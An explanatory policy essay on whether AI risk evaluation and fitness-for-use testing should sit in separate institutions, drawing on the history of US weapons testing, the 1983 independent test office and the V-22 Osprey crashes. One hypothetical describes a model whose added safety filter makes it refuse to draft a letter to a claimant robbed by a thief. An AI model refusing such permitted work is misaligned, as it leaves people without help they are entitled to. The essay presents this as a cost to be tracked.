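# Should AI risk evaluation be institutionally separated from fitness-for-use testing?

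## Two kinds of test and what it means to separate them

Governments and companies test AI models (the trained programs behind chatbots and coding tools) to find out whether a model could do serious harm and whether it works well enough for a particular job. The two kinds of test call for different skills, and different people act on the results. Policymakers deciding whether one organisation should run both have only a short history of AI policy to draw on.

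The United States Department of Defense has for decades divided its weapons testing into two kinds, developmental and operational. Since Congress created an independent operational test office in 1983, the department has kept them under different officials. This division does not correspond exactly to the one between AI risk evaluation and fitness-for-use testing, which limits how far lessons from weapons testing apply to AI.

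### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building a system, and the testers work closely with them. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), the standing instruction on this work, lists eighteen tasks. These include assessing whether the system complies with its specification, identifying its capabilities, limitations and deficiencies, and assessing its safety. Testers also give the programme manager, the official who has to deliver the system on time and within budget, data for tracing the cause of a failure. Suppose the army orders a radio that must work at minus 20 degrees. Developmental testers put it in a cold chamber, find that the battery dies at minus 12, and send the radio back to the engineers.

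The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. For example, an infantry company might carry a radio over hills at night while an opposing force jams the signal. A radio that met its full specification can still fail this test if soldiers in thick gloves cannot turn the dial.

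Engineers have a pair of terms for the same contrast. In the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), advisers to the Secretary of Defense match developmental testing with verification, which establishes that a system meets its requirements, and operational testing with validation, which establishes that it performs as intended. The order matters too. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the traditional sequence for Air Force aircraft. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. Failure there sends it back to developmental testing, and success clears it for the field. (The committee thought so sharp a line unworkable for AI, whose developers go on retraining a model after it enters service.)

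Operational testing ends in two verdicts, effectiveness and suitability. A system is effective if it accomplishes its mission. The Department of Defense's instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) applies this definition to the unit equipped with the system, not just the machine. A system is suitable if it is reliable, maintainable and usable enough to field, and the official definition also covers availability, safety, logistics and training, among other things. Michael DiGennaro, a technologist at the U.S. Army Operational Test Command, describes effectiveness as whether the new system helps soldiers do their job better than what they use now, and suitability as how hard it is to operate and maintain. A radio can pass on effectiveness and fail on suitability if it helps a unit succeed in a night exercise but needs a technician every second day.

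Distinguishing the two kinds of test doesn't determine who does the testing. According to a guidebook chapter on the website of the operational test office (DOT&E), readers should take "developmental" and "operational" as broad types of testing, "not as the testing controlled by a particular organization". The kinds of AI test should be read the same way.

### One model, two tests

AI risk evaluation assesses whether an AI model could cause serious harm, through what it can do or what it tends to do. The part that measures abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, is called dangerous-capability evaluation. Fitness-for-use testing checks whether an AI system works well enough to buy or deploy for a given task and given users.

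A hypothetical company has trained a new model and plans to offer it to anyone who pays. A government benefits office wants to use it to draft letters telling claimants about decisions, missing documents and appeal deadlines.

The risk evaluators run dangerous-capability tests. They give the model a practice network and hacking tools and see how far into the network it gets. They also compare novices who attempt an intrusion with the model's help to novices who attempt one alone. To learn what the model tends to do, they check whether it refuses a user who clearly intends a crime and whether it takes harmful steps that nobody requested.

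The fitness testers instead have forty caseworkers use the model for a month on copies of real files, with the office's slow computers and phone calls interrupting them. They count the letters with a wrong sum or deadline and time how long caseworkers take to correct a draft. The model is effective if caseworkers get accurate letters out faster than they did with the old templates. The testers may still find it unsuitable if the service drops out every Monday morning or new staff need a week's training to use it.

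A good result on one test is no evidence about the other. There are four combinations, and they call for different decisions.

| Cyberattack evaluation | Letter-drafting trial | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The company may release the model, and the office may adopt it. |
| Pass | Fail | The company may release the model. The office should not use it for letters, though other customers may find it good for other work. |
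| Fail | Pass | The company should not release the model in its present form to the office or to anyone else. It may add safeguards or restrict access, and the evaluators then test again. |
| Fail | Fail | The company should hold the model back and the office should look elsewhere. Better letters would not reopen the question of release. |

The table is lopsided because the two failures differ in reach. Bad letters affect one office and one task. A model that can break into a hospital's network can do so for any customer, and most of the people harmed are not customers, so the quality of its letters cannot count in its favour. A "pass" also means less in the cyberattack column. The caseworkers can say that 97 letters in 100 were correct, while the risk evaluators can say only that they did not get a dangerous result with the time, tools and skill they had.

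The two kinds of test also affect each other when a company changes the model in response to one of them. Suppose the model fails the cyberattack evaluation, and the company adds a filter that blocks requests about breaking into accounts. The model passes when the evaluators test it again, but in the benefits office it now declines to write to a claimant whose account a thief has emptied. The caseworkers ran their trial on the earlier version, so their results no longer describe the current product. Each group of testers therefore needs to hear about changes prompted by the other's results, whoever employs them.

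The same measurement can even count for a model in one kind of test and against it in the other. A team that defends government networks might try the model as a tool for finding flaws in its own software and count skill at this as effectiveness, while a risk evaluator would count the same skill as a hazard.

### The parts of institutional separation

Institutional separation means placing two functions in bodies with different heads, reporting lines, budgets and staff. How much the separation matters also depends on who gets the data and who can block a decision. The operational test office is a useful example because Congress wrote most of these features into law and did not treat them all the same way.

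Its head, the Director, is a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The President can remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The chief developmental tester of a weapons programme has no such standing. According to DAU's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), a manual from the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, that tester typically belongs to the programme office. Yet the job calls for a critical eye, because it includes asking whether the contractor tested too little or in a biased way.

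The two offices also have different reporting lines. The Director may take views to the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval, and the Director and staff are independent of all officials responsible for acquisition, which means developing and buying equipment. The law also bars anyone from giving the Director responsibility for developmental testing, beyond offering advice. According to the Defense Science Board, the developmental test office reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. Each side approves its own rules. The Director approved the 2024 instruction on operational testing, while the under secretary approved the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual published under the department's new name. But the two offices publish a joint list of the programmes they oversee, which included about 270 in 2023.

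Funding is only partly separate. The President's budget must show the operational test office's own funds in a separate statement, but under a different section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the money for the operational tests that must precede full production comes from the funds of the weapon under test. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) argues that under this kind of arrangement, the programmes in the worst trouble may set aside the least for operational testing, because programme staff prefer to spend on development.

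The rules on staff are stricter. The contractor's employees may not take part in the operational tests of a major weapon, except to do work that the Pentagon plans for them to do when the weapon is used in combat. A contractor that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it.

Congress let the two kinds of testing share data by giving the Director access to every department record that the Director considers necessary. Integrated testing goes further by having developmental and operational evaluators plan jointly, so that both can use the same events and data, and then judge separately. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, such an event must still serve its original developmental purpose. Sharing saves money, but it can also weaken the separation. In 1987 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the operational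 test office had in many cases copied its reports word for word from the armed services' documents. Officials agreed with the finding and blamed a shortage of staff. In its first years, then, the office had its own head but often did not form its own judgement. The National Research Council reported that by 1998 the office relied less on the services' reports.

The law gives the Director a strong power to block testing and a weaker power to block full production. Operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the Director approves the test plans in writing, and the Director also decides how many copies of the weapon the testers get. After the tests, the Pentagon may not make a final decision to go beyond the first small production run until the Director has reported to the Secretary and the defence committees in Congress have the report. The U.S. Code does not require the report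 to be favourable, so a Director who finds a weapon ineffective can delay full production and embarrass its sponsors, but the Pentagon may then go ahead. DAU likewise teaches that test results in general inform the decision maker, who alone decides how much weight to give them.

Two functions can therefore be separate in some respects and joined in others, and so could the two kinds of AI test. One agency might employ both the cyberattack evaluators and the people who run the letter trial, under a single head, with a protected budget for each group. Two agencies under different ministers might rent the same computers and read the same logs. CAISI, a small centre in the US Commerce Department, is responsible for both kinds of test. A proposal to "separate" them is unclear until its author specifies which parts would be separate.

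### Two ways of mapping the military case onto AI

It remains to decide which military test corresponds to which AI test. There are two reasonable answers, and they contradict each other.

In content, AI risk evaluation resembles developmental testing, because both look for limits and failures before a system reaches users and both benefit from closeness to the builders. The letter trial resembles operational testing, because it uses typical users and realistic conditions and judges how well the whole job is done. By this comparison, the office that Congress worked to protect corresponds to the people who count mistakes in letters, and the cyberattack evaluators correspond to testers inside the programme office.

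The pairing reverses if the tests are matched by independence. The Pentagon's protected office judges fitness for use, whereas most proposals for AI oversight seek independence for risk evaluation, so the evaluator of cyberattack skills would correspond to the Director. Some of the original reasons for the Director's independence also apply to that evaluator. The National Research Council observed that programme staff have an incentive to hold back bad news that could delay or end their programme, and Congress's recognition of this was a primary motive for creating the operational test office. An AI company with a release date has a similar incentive when a cyberattack evaluation goes badly. It also has an incentive to hold back bad results about the letters, but a benefits office can read the letters itself.

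The lesson that military history offers for AI depends on how military tests are matched to AI tests. If the Pentagon neglects developmental testing and weapons suffer for it, matching the tests by content makes the episode a warning about neglecting AI risk evaluation. Matching them by independence makes it a warning about neglecting the less protected function, which in most AI proposals is fitness-for-use testing.

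Neither mapping is exact, and the biggest difference concerns specifications. Developmental testing checks a system against a specification written beforehand. Testers also hunt for security holes and put the system under stress, but a deficiency still means a shortfall in something the buyer wanted. Dangerous-capability evaluation looks for abilities that nobody specified. For example, no contract for a letter-writing model mentions breaking into networks, and if the model can do it, the problem is an ability it has rather than one it lacks. Evaluators also have to decide when to stop looking, because they have no specification that would show when they had checked everything.

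The military and AI tests also differ in purpose. Developmental and operational testers both check, at different stages, whether the same weapon will do what its buyer needs, so both are testing fitness for use. The two AI tests serve people with different interests. Fitness-for-use testing serves the benefits office and its claimants, while risk evaluation serves anyone whose network the model might help to attack.

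The question is whether the body that judges if an AI model could cause serious harm should have a different head, reporting line, budget and staff from the body that judges if an AI system works well enough for a given job. Independence from the developer is a separate matter. One public agency could run both tests while being independent of every AI company, and two separate agencies could both depend on the developer for access to the model. Deciding to separate the two bodies would still leave open whether they should share data, computers and test events, and whether either should be able to hold up a release.

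## Congress creates an independent operational test office, 1983

Before 1983, each of the American armed services planned, ran, evaluated and reported on the operational tests of its own weapons. A service that had spent years developing a helicopter also controlled the field trial that might lead to its cancellation. According to the General Accounting Office's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), Congress created an independent operational test office because of reports that this conflict of interest had led to inadequate testing and that troops had received weapons that performed poorly.

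### From the 1970 panel to the 1983 law

Criticism of the Pentagon's testing had grown since the late 1960s. According to the National Research Council, the test agencies of that time were short of money and facilities and had high staff turnover. Many were under the command of the organisations developing the weapons, and their findings passed through layers of officials before reaching a service chief.

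In July 1969 the President and the Secretary of Defense appointed a panel of outsiders, most of them unfamiliar with the department, to study how it worked. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Report to the President and the Secretary of Defense* (1970) found that lower levels of the department submerged or compromised differences of opinion, so the President and the Secretary did not see all their options. The economist George Stigler, a panel member, wrote in an added statement that operational testing was "almost non-existent" in weapons buying, and he gave the highest priority to the panel's proposal to introduce it systematically. Acquisition Talk's *4 recommendations from George Stigler on weapons acquisition* (2019) reprints his statement.

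In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to send it operational test results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense told each service to assign the tests to a field command independent of the weapon's developers and its eventual users. The navy's test command, for example, answered directly to the Chief of Naval Operations. GAO's *Navy Weapons Testing* (1989) describes such commands as impartial judges with no vested interest in the systems under development.

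This reform took the testers out of the programme offices but left them inside a service, so an admiral who received a critical report on a ship might also be someone who wanted the ship. Several offices around the Secretary of Defense had some part in operational testing, but none was responsible for all of it. In *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a July 1983 paper from the Heritage Foundation think tank, Asman (1983) complained that the Pentagon was still rushing weapons into production without thorough, realistic tests. Asman wrote that many defence experts had been urging an independent office since the 1970 panel.

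Congress enacted the law that September, and it took effect on 1 November. The services' agencies continued to run the tests. The new office approved the test plans, watched the trials and gave Congress and the Secretary its own judgement of the results.

### What each protection prevents

Unlike a serving officer, a civilian Director confirmed by the Senate does not depend on a general for promotion. The current law, in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the President to choose the Director solely for fitness and without regard to party. But the Director has no fixed term and can be dismissed by the President, who must explain the dismissal to Congress.

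Direct access stops other officials from softening bad news on its way up. Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* lists amendments that changed how much access the Director has. The law originally had the Director report to the Secretary without anyone's review or approval. Congress struck out that provision in 1993. A year later it gave the Director the right to communicate views to the Secretary and deputy without anyone's consent, but the law no longer specifies a reporting line. The Director's reports to Congress are better protected. Under the text in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, the defence committees must receive the Director's report on a weapon exactly as the Secretary received it, though the Secretary may attach comments.

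Independence from acquisition officials means that the people who must defend a purchase do not supervise the person judging it. In early 1987 the office itself proposed moving the testing functions under the official in charge of acquisition, according to *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (Conahan, 1989), testimony by a senior GAO official. GAO opposed the idea. In 2025 Congress added a duty that, like that proposal, ties testing more closely to acquisition: the Director must ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system.

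In the same dispute, the office also planned to take control of both developmental and operational testing, and Congress responded in late 1987 by barring the Director from responsibility for developmental testing. The bar prevents the Director from judging a weapon after shaping its earlier tests, when the Director would be tempted to overlook whatever those tests had missed. In 1990, however, GAO found that the Director's independence was in jeopardy because the Director chaired a committee on test resources and could still influence which developmental test equipment the services used.

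This provision is the most relevant to the AI question, but its reasoning only partly applies. An official responsible for both kinds of weapons test would be checking their own work at the second stage. The two AI tests are not stages of one judgement, so a body that ran both would face a similar conflict only if its work on one gave it a stake in the other, for example if it had helped the company design the filter that later made the letters worse.

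The rule on full-rate production prevents the Pentagon from buying a whole fleet before testing it. Manufacturers begin with a small run, called low-rate initial production. The 1983 law made the Pentagon wait for the Director's report before deciding to go beyond that run. The requirement that initial operational testing be complete came later, in October 1986, according to notes in the U.S. Code. A study based entirely on computer models, simulations or documents does not satisfy that requirement.

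The small run can begin without an operational test, which is a serious gap. GAO examined ten Navy decisions to begin low-rate production in fiscal years 1985 to 1988 and found that only three had followed operational testing. It warned that by the full-rate decision, the Pentagon had often committed most of the money and could usually slow production but not stop it. The run can also be large. The Pentagon's inspector general objected that a request for 40 C-17 transport aircraft, out of a planned 210, was in effect a full-rate decision. An AI company has no production line to hold back, so a comparable rule would have to limit how many people could use a model before testing was complete.

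The office cannot veto a purchase. It can demand more tests but has no fund to pay for them. The National Research Council proposed giving it access to a reserve. The panel reasoned that programme managers might test earlier and more thoroughly if they knew the Director could both order a test and pay for it.

Since December 2025, programmes on an alternative route have been exempt from the production rule and need not hold an initial operational test. The provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk, opens this route to programmes that the Secretary designates and to new programmes involving software and related hardware. The Director keeps unrestricted access to their raw data and must still evaluate it independently, but can no longer hold up testing by requiring a particular test plan or advance approval. The same act obliges the Secretary to request enough money for the office, whose staff the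 Pentagon had cut earlier in 2025.

### The incentives behind the tests

The National Research Council's 1998 panel explained why these protections were needed even among conscientious people doing their best for their country and their own positions. It admitted to exaggerating a little for clarity. The panel used the economists' distinction between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. An agent will do exactly what the principal wants only if the principal can monitor everything or the agent takes over the principal's entire stake. Citizens delegate defence to Congress, which delegates it to the Pentagon, and neither condition holds at either step.

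Programme managers win promotion by getting their weapon to the next stage of approval, so they protect the schedule and tend to put off fixing faults. They may also have an honest reason to say little about a fault. A manager may know that it is easy to repair, but legislators cannot check this and might cancel a sound programme.

Testers should be indifferent to the result, but programme staff can influence them to design trials that partly reflect the programme's view. The pressure can continue after the trial, when six to eight people, including representatives of the programme manager, hold a "scoring conference" to decide which breakdowns count as failures and which to leave out of the main evaluation. Few senior officials in the services will propose cancelling a mediocre weapon in their own area. They send it back for more development instead.

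Members of Congress want jobs in their districts and do not want the blame for a costly failure. The public holds Congress responsible if it keeps funding a flawed weapon, while the Pentagon gets the credit for a success. Legislators therefore ask for more oversight than programme staff would choose, but they also know much less. The panel ranked the participants by how much usable information they had. From least to most, they were the public, the press, legislators, the operational test office, the department's management, the contractor and the programme staff. The office could therefore tell Congress a good deal, though it knew less than the people it was checking.

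The panel cited a model in which additional oversight leads to less testing, and it did not conclude that more oversight is always better. But it suspected that contractors would leave more problems unsolved if they did not face a decision that could stop the programme.

In this account, the Pentagon officials who buy a weapon also promote it. A benefits office choosing a model to write letters may have less reason to hide a bad trial, since its own caseworkers would have to work with whatever it chose. But an official who had publicly promised the new system could behave much like a programme manager. The case for protecting fitness testers is therefore weaker where the buyer only wants to know whether the product works.

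### Sergeant York and the office's weak start

The Sergeant York was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect the army's armoured units. In June 1985 GAO reported that the Pentagon had started producing it and four other weapons without operational test results that were critical to judging their performance. The original plans had called for those results before production. The Secretary of Defense cancelled the gun later that year. Conahan told a Senate subcommittee that many people had applauded the end of such programmes, but that the programmes should never have got so far.

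In the twelve years before its report, the National Research Council knew of only four major weapons programs that many observers thought had been terminated mainly because of failure in operational tests. The Sergeant York gun was one of them. Not everyone accepted that explanation, even for these four. The gun's history shows that a realistic trial can help end a weapons program, but can come too late to save much of the money. It is weaker evidence for the value of the new office, because the office was less than two years old when the gun was cancelled.

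The 1987 GAO review that found the office copying the services' reports also credited it with improving their test plans. But the office's staff watched few trials in person and kept unreliable records of some of their main activities. The Pentagon formally disagreed with most of the findings, although the office's own officials had accepted them. Conahan testified that two years later the office had still not corrected the problems.

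A second review, in 1988, covered six systems, including the Tomahawk cruise missile and the Aquila drone. The office's reports to Congress on these systems contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and most contained both. Congress had created the office partly to get accounts that the services had not filtered. The law protected the Director's right to disagree with a service, but the office also needed people at the test range to find out whether it had reason to.

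### The 1997 review of 13 weapons

In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on acquisition law made the opposite complaint, that the office demanded unnecessary oversight and too much detail. The Defense Department proposed reducing the office's authority in 1994, but Congress did not adopt the changes. Two senators then asked GAO to find out what difference the office made.

GAO studied 13 weapons between June 1996 and March 1997. It interviewed 12 of the office's staff and 27 people from the services' test agencies, and checked their accounts against plans, reports and letters where it could. The table shows the number of weapons for which GAO credited the office with each type of change.

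| Change | Weapons, of 13 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic tests | 9 | Typical aircrews tested a new radar, replacing crews from the engineering trials. |
| More testing | 8 | The navy added a full-scale assault to the planned trial of a landing ship. |
| Better data or analysis | 7 | Testers of the same ship measured how well it moved troops ashore, where the navy had focused on technical specifications. |
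| Further tests after the first trial | 6 | The air force continued testing mass parachute drops from the C-17. |
| A conclusion different from the service's | 5 | The air force called a surveillance aircraft suitable "with deficiencies", and the office called it unsuitable as tested. |

The extra testing exposed a design flaw in the Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile. The army had made more than 50 design changes since the first operational trial in 1993. It considered technical tests sufficient and planned its next operational test for 1998, more than a year after full production was to begin. The office insisted on an earlier test and required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing. Some missiles then failed to leave the tube when the gunner pulled the trigger, because of a badly designed pin and its wiring, and the army redesigned the part.

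The air force thought it unnecessary to test a mass parachute drop from the C-17 before the production decision, but the office forced a test. It showed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could make parachutes partly deflate or collapse. To avoid this, the aircraft had to fly so far apart that dropping a brigade would take two and a half hours, while the army was considering a requirement of about 30 minutes.

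Tests could also help a weapon's supporters. At the office's insistence, the army ran the upgraded Apache helicopter and the older model in the same exercises. Testers credited the upgraded model with 300 kills and the older one with 75. The upgraded model never fired on its own side, while the older one did so 34 times.

GAO chose only expensive weapons that both the office and the service's testers said the office had affected, so its review was bound to find some influence. The review cannot show whether the findings apply to other programmes, whether the office deterred bad practice, or whether the additional tests were worth their cost. The faults in individual weapons are better evidence than the totals, because testers observed those faults directly, as when a missile stuck in its tube.

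GAO found at least one dispute in nearly every case. The services argued about how, when and how much to test, but not about whether to test. They generally wanted less testing and accepted more risk. They also disputed the Director's authority over follow-on tests, which check repairs after the decision to begin full-rate production. In two cases the air force sent the office its follow-on test plans too late to review properly and did not expect to wait for approval. The army considered further tests of its M1A2 tank unnecessary, although the turret had moved without a command and a machine gun had fired by accident. The office secured the tests. The faults recurred, and the army needed another round of changes to fix them.

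The Pentagon approved full production of the M1A2 even after the office found it unsuitable. It did the same for the C-17 and for the Joint STARS surveillance aircraft, which had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria.

The services' own testers were more favourable. Almost all their commanders supported an independent office, and the commanders' staff, who were not fully independent themselves, said the office's separate backing made it easier to take positions that weapon buyers disliked. GAO called the office's independence from the officials who develop and buy weapons the foundation of its effectiveness. But in its 13 cases, GAO did not compare separate developmental and operational testers with an equally independent body that did both jobs.

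### The objection from cost and delay

Programme managers have long complained that independent testers demand too much. The office itself costs little. In fiscal year 1997 it had 41 authorised posts and about $11.4 million to oversee operational testing of 219 programmes. Most of the expense is in the tests it asks for, which the programmes pay for.

The National Research Council calculated how many missiles a test could use up. Suppose the Pentagon plans to buy 1,000 missiles that should come within lethal range of their targets at least 80 per cent of the time. Testers want to estimate the true rate to within 5 percentage points, with 90 per cent confidence. The standard formula gives 1.645² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or about 174 firings, and adjusting for the limited stock of 1,000 reduces this to 148. The test would destroy almost 15 per cent of the arsenal, and testing in several kinds of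 terrain or weather would require more firings. The panel concluded that for complex weapons, standard statistics alone often cannot support the verdict the law requires from the Director, at least on a reasonable budget.

For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the military services which programmes had significant disputes with the office in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. They named 42 of the 454 programmes under its oversight, about 9 per cent. GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes and judged that the office had valid concerns in all of them. Three involved considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. Settling the disputes over the F-35 fighter and a new version of the DDG-51 destroyer involved hundreds of millions of dollars in additional costs.

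The services had strong reason to name their worst cases, so 42 is unlikely to greatly understate the number of serious disputes. But it omits some of the cost of independent testing, because a programme that paid for a larger trial without objecting would not be counted. Good figures for the total cost were hard to find, and as late as 2017 Congress had to order the Pentagon to develop a method for collecting consistent data on test costs.

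An assessment commissioned in 2011 by the under secretary in charge of acquisition found no significant evidence that testers typically cause unplanned costs or delays. This finding carries some weight because the acquisition side had been complaining that they did. DOT&E has also defended itself with a statistical study of delayed programmes, which found that problems with a weapon's performance affected the length of a delay, while problems in conducting the tests did not. The office had an obvious interest in this result, but it fits the Javelin's history, in which the test exposed an existing fault in the missile.

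The same study found longer delays when operational testing revealed problems than when developmental testing did. Some of the problems found later may have been harder to fix, but engineers also have less room to change a weapon late in its development. A presidential commission on defence management had made a related criticism in 1986, finding that the two kinds of testing "have been too divorced" and that the Pentagon began operational tests too late.

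## The V-22 Osprey: a hazard left untested before the operational trial

The V-22 Osprey entered its main operational trial in late 1999 after little testing of one known hazard. The following April, an Osprey encountered that hazard during a night exercise, and 19 Marines died.

The Osprey is a tiltrotor. It takes off like a helicopter, with the two large rotors on its wingtips pointing upwards, then tilts them forward to fly like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace transport helicopters that had entered service in the 1960s. Bell and Boeing built it for the Naval Air Systems Command, whose test pilots shared the developmental flying with the companies' pilots. Marines from a separate squadron flew the operational trial.

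### How one rotor can lose lift before the other

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft descends steeply with little forward speed, it sinks into its own downwash. Air then circulates in a ring, down through the rotor, outwards and up again, and the rotor loses lift. Engineers call this vortex ring state. Adding power, a pilot's natural response, makes it worse. The pilot has to lower the nose and gain forward speed until the rotor reaches undisturbed air, losing height in the process.

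Any helicopter can enter vortex ring state. Near the ground, this usually causes a hard landing, because the whole aircraft sinks together. The Osprey's rotors are far apart, so one can lose lift while the other keeps it, and the aircraft then rolls towards the side that lost lift. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, a four-member inquiry that the Secretary of Defense appointed in December 2000, thought that steering could cause this. When the pilot turns at low speed, the controls tilt one rotor back and the other forward, which can push the inner rotor into vortex ring state before the outer one. A pilot who tries to roll back the other way may make the imbalance worse.

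### The tests that the programme cut

The programme's safety analysts had foreseen part of this in 1995, when they opened a record on loss of lift and rated the hazard as potentially catastrophic but remote. They did not mention a roll, and the only control they entered for the hazard was "Training".

Development flying under the final test programme began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. The handling test plan, which included vortex ring state, had 103 test conditions. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), the programme cut these to 49 to save money and catch up on schedule, and pilots flew only 33. The 16 they left out were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavy aircraft, roughly how a loaded transport comes in to land.

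The V-22's flight manual warned crews not to descend faster than 800 feet a minute below 40 knots. Developmental pilots had checked that this limit was safe. Flying above 10,000 feet, they tried ten combinations of airspeed and descent rate below 40 knots, seven of them at more than 800 feet a minute. According to the V-22 panel, a further reason for stopping there was that the operational testers told the Naval Air Systems Command they could run their trial within the limit. The command therefore did not go on to find out where vortex ring state began or what warning a pilot would feel.

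Developmental pilots had also flown only four formation flights, totalling 11.7 hours, although Marines would normally fly the Osprey in groups. The programme asked for 21 waivers to begin the operational trial, 11 of them for serious deficiencies that developmental testing had found. The Navy's inspection board cleared the aircraft based on plans to fix its unresolved deficiencies.

### The crash at Marana

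On the night of 8 April 2000, two Ospreys approached the airport at Marana, Arizona, to practise an evacuation. The lead aircraft arrived about 2,000 feet too high, with an unexpected tailwind. Its pilots chose to descend steeply rather than make a second approach. The pilot of the other aircraft followed, fell behind and descended quickly to catch up. He was slowing down and moving back into position when his aircraft rolled over about 300 feet above the ground.

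In a DoD briefing (2000) that May, the Marine Corps said he was descending at more than 1,000 feet a minute. By July the figure was more than 1,800, and the panel later put it above 2,000, at 40 knots. All three figures exceed the limit.

Marine leaders put most of the blame on the crews. At a second DoD briefing (2000) in July, Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine aviation, preferred the term "human factors" to "pilot error". But a statement from the Commandant of the Marine Corps called the pilot's drive to complete the mission "the fatal flaw". McCorkle barred both pilots of the lead aircraft from commanding a flight for six months. He argued that helicopter pilots had long known about vortex ring state, that the Osprey had stayed in the air well beyond the point where a helicopter would have crashed, and that either crew could have broken off the approach. The lead aircraft's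 cockpit recording supports the last point, since its crew mentioned going round again.

The limit in the manual was also sound, as the panel's figures show.

| Flight | Descent, feet per minute | Forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the flight manual | 800 | Below 40 knots |
| Fastest descents tested before the crash | 1,700 and 1,600 | 8 and 40 knots |
| Marana aircraft when it lost control | More than 2,000 | 40 knots |
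| Tests after the crash that reached full vortex ring state | 2,600 to 3,900 | Below 40 knots |

A crew that descended at no more than 800 feet a minute would have had a wide safety margin. Further testing probably wouldn't have changed that limit, but it could have shown pilots what would happen if they descended much faster.

The pilots had been poorly informed about vortex ring state. The manual did not discuss it, and a wording error put the manual's warning under emergency procedures for "settling with power", which to a naval pilot means having too little engine power to stay up. The naval term for vortex ring state is "power settling". The engineer who wrote the warning and the analyst who wrote the 1995 record had both trained as Army pilots, and the Army uses the two terms the other way round. The document clearing the aircraft for the trial did not mention the hazard. Three of the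 four pilots at Marana had flown the CH-53 helicopter, whose manual gave no figure for a safe descent.

Experience with the Osprey may have misled them too. McCorkle said that some pilots had descended at 1,200 feet a minute without trouble. Shortly before the crash, the second aircraft had been able to pull out of a descent of more than 3,700 feet a minute and climb because it still had forward speed. McCorkle thought this might have given its pilot a false sense of security.

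The Navy's legal investigators judged the Osprey less forgiving than a conventional helicopter, because one would probably have hit the ground upright. McCorkle disagreed with a related finding, that the loss of control was more extreme than in most rotorcraft, recalling a violent CH-53 crash in Korea that killed 17 Marines. His example shows that helicopters can also crash this way, but not why the Osprey's crews had no warning of the roll. The operational test office reported that officials knew vortex ring state was possible when they set the limits for the trial, but did not expect the aircraft to roll as it did.

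The aircraft exceeded its limit because of the crews' conduct, but nobody could tell them how little warning of vortex ring state they would get because the tests had not been done. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that officials believed the pilot could still have managed a heavy landing with adequate warning. After the crash, test pilots entered full vortex ring state seven times in only 57 test events and found that the Osprey gave less warning than most helicopters. The programme could have learned this before carrying passengers.

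### Two verdicts from the same trial

The trial ended in July 2000. The Navy's operational testers, who had run it, judged the Osprey effective, and suitable for operations from land. That October, Dady wrote in *MV-22 Deemed Operationally Effective, Suitable*, an article from the Naval Air Systems Command's public affairs staff, that the aircraft had entered the trial with fewer deficiencies than any other in naval aviation history.

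The operational test office reached a different verdict from the same data. In November its Director, Philip Coyle, found the Osprey effective but not suitable. It had flown an average of 0.6 hours between failures, against a requirement of 1.4, and it needed too much maintenance. Coyle also warned that a pilot might accidentally exceed the descent limit at night or under fire, and that the first sign of trouble might be an uncontrollable roll. He doubted the Navy testers' finding that the limit made no difference to operations, because it might restrict how Marines could manoeuvre in an assault. He asked for more developmental testing, followed by trials with several heavily loaded aircraft flying close together.

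On 30 November, at another DoD briefing (2000), McCorkle's deputy, Brigadier General James Amos, answered that any new aircraft needs a lot of maintenance at first. The share of Ospreys fit to fly had risen from 57 per cent during the trial to 73 per cent in early November. Amos did not regard vortex ring state as a problem, because a pilot who stayed within the limits would never enter it.

Eleven days later another Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing all four Marines on board. The cause was different. Flight International reported that a bundle of wires had worn through a hydraulic line, and the line burst. When the pilot reset the flight controls, a software fault made the aircraft uncontrollable. No one had noticed the fault in laboratories or in flight for more than four years.

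The Navy had planned to decide on full-rate production that winter. According to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey* (2003), the Navy first put off the decision because of the office's findings, then, after the crash, put it off again and stopped all flying.

### Testing in stages, 2002 to 2005

In 2001 the panel advised the Pentagon to keep the Osprey, cut production to a minimum and return it to flight in phases, with a review before each. The aircraft flew again in May 2002. From then on, each block of tests could begin only when the tests it depended on were complete. Engineers first checked the flight-control software on the ground, and the descent tests came next.

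Carroll, the programme's spokesman, describes two phases of testing in *V-22 Starts High Rate of Descent Testing*. Pilots first confirmed that the aircraft was safe up to the existing limit, then went past it to find where vortex ring state began. Lewis, an aviation journalist, reported that they entered vortex ring state at a descent rate of 2,000 feet a minute and a speed of 16 knots, and recovered by tilting the rotors forward.

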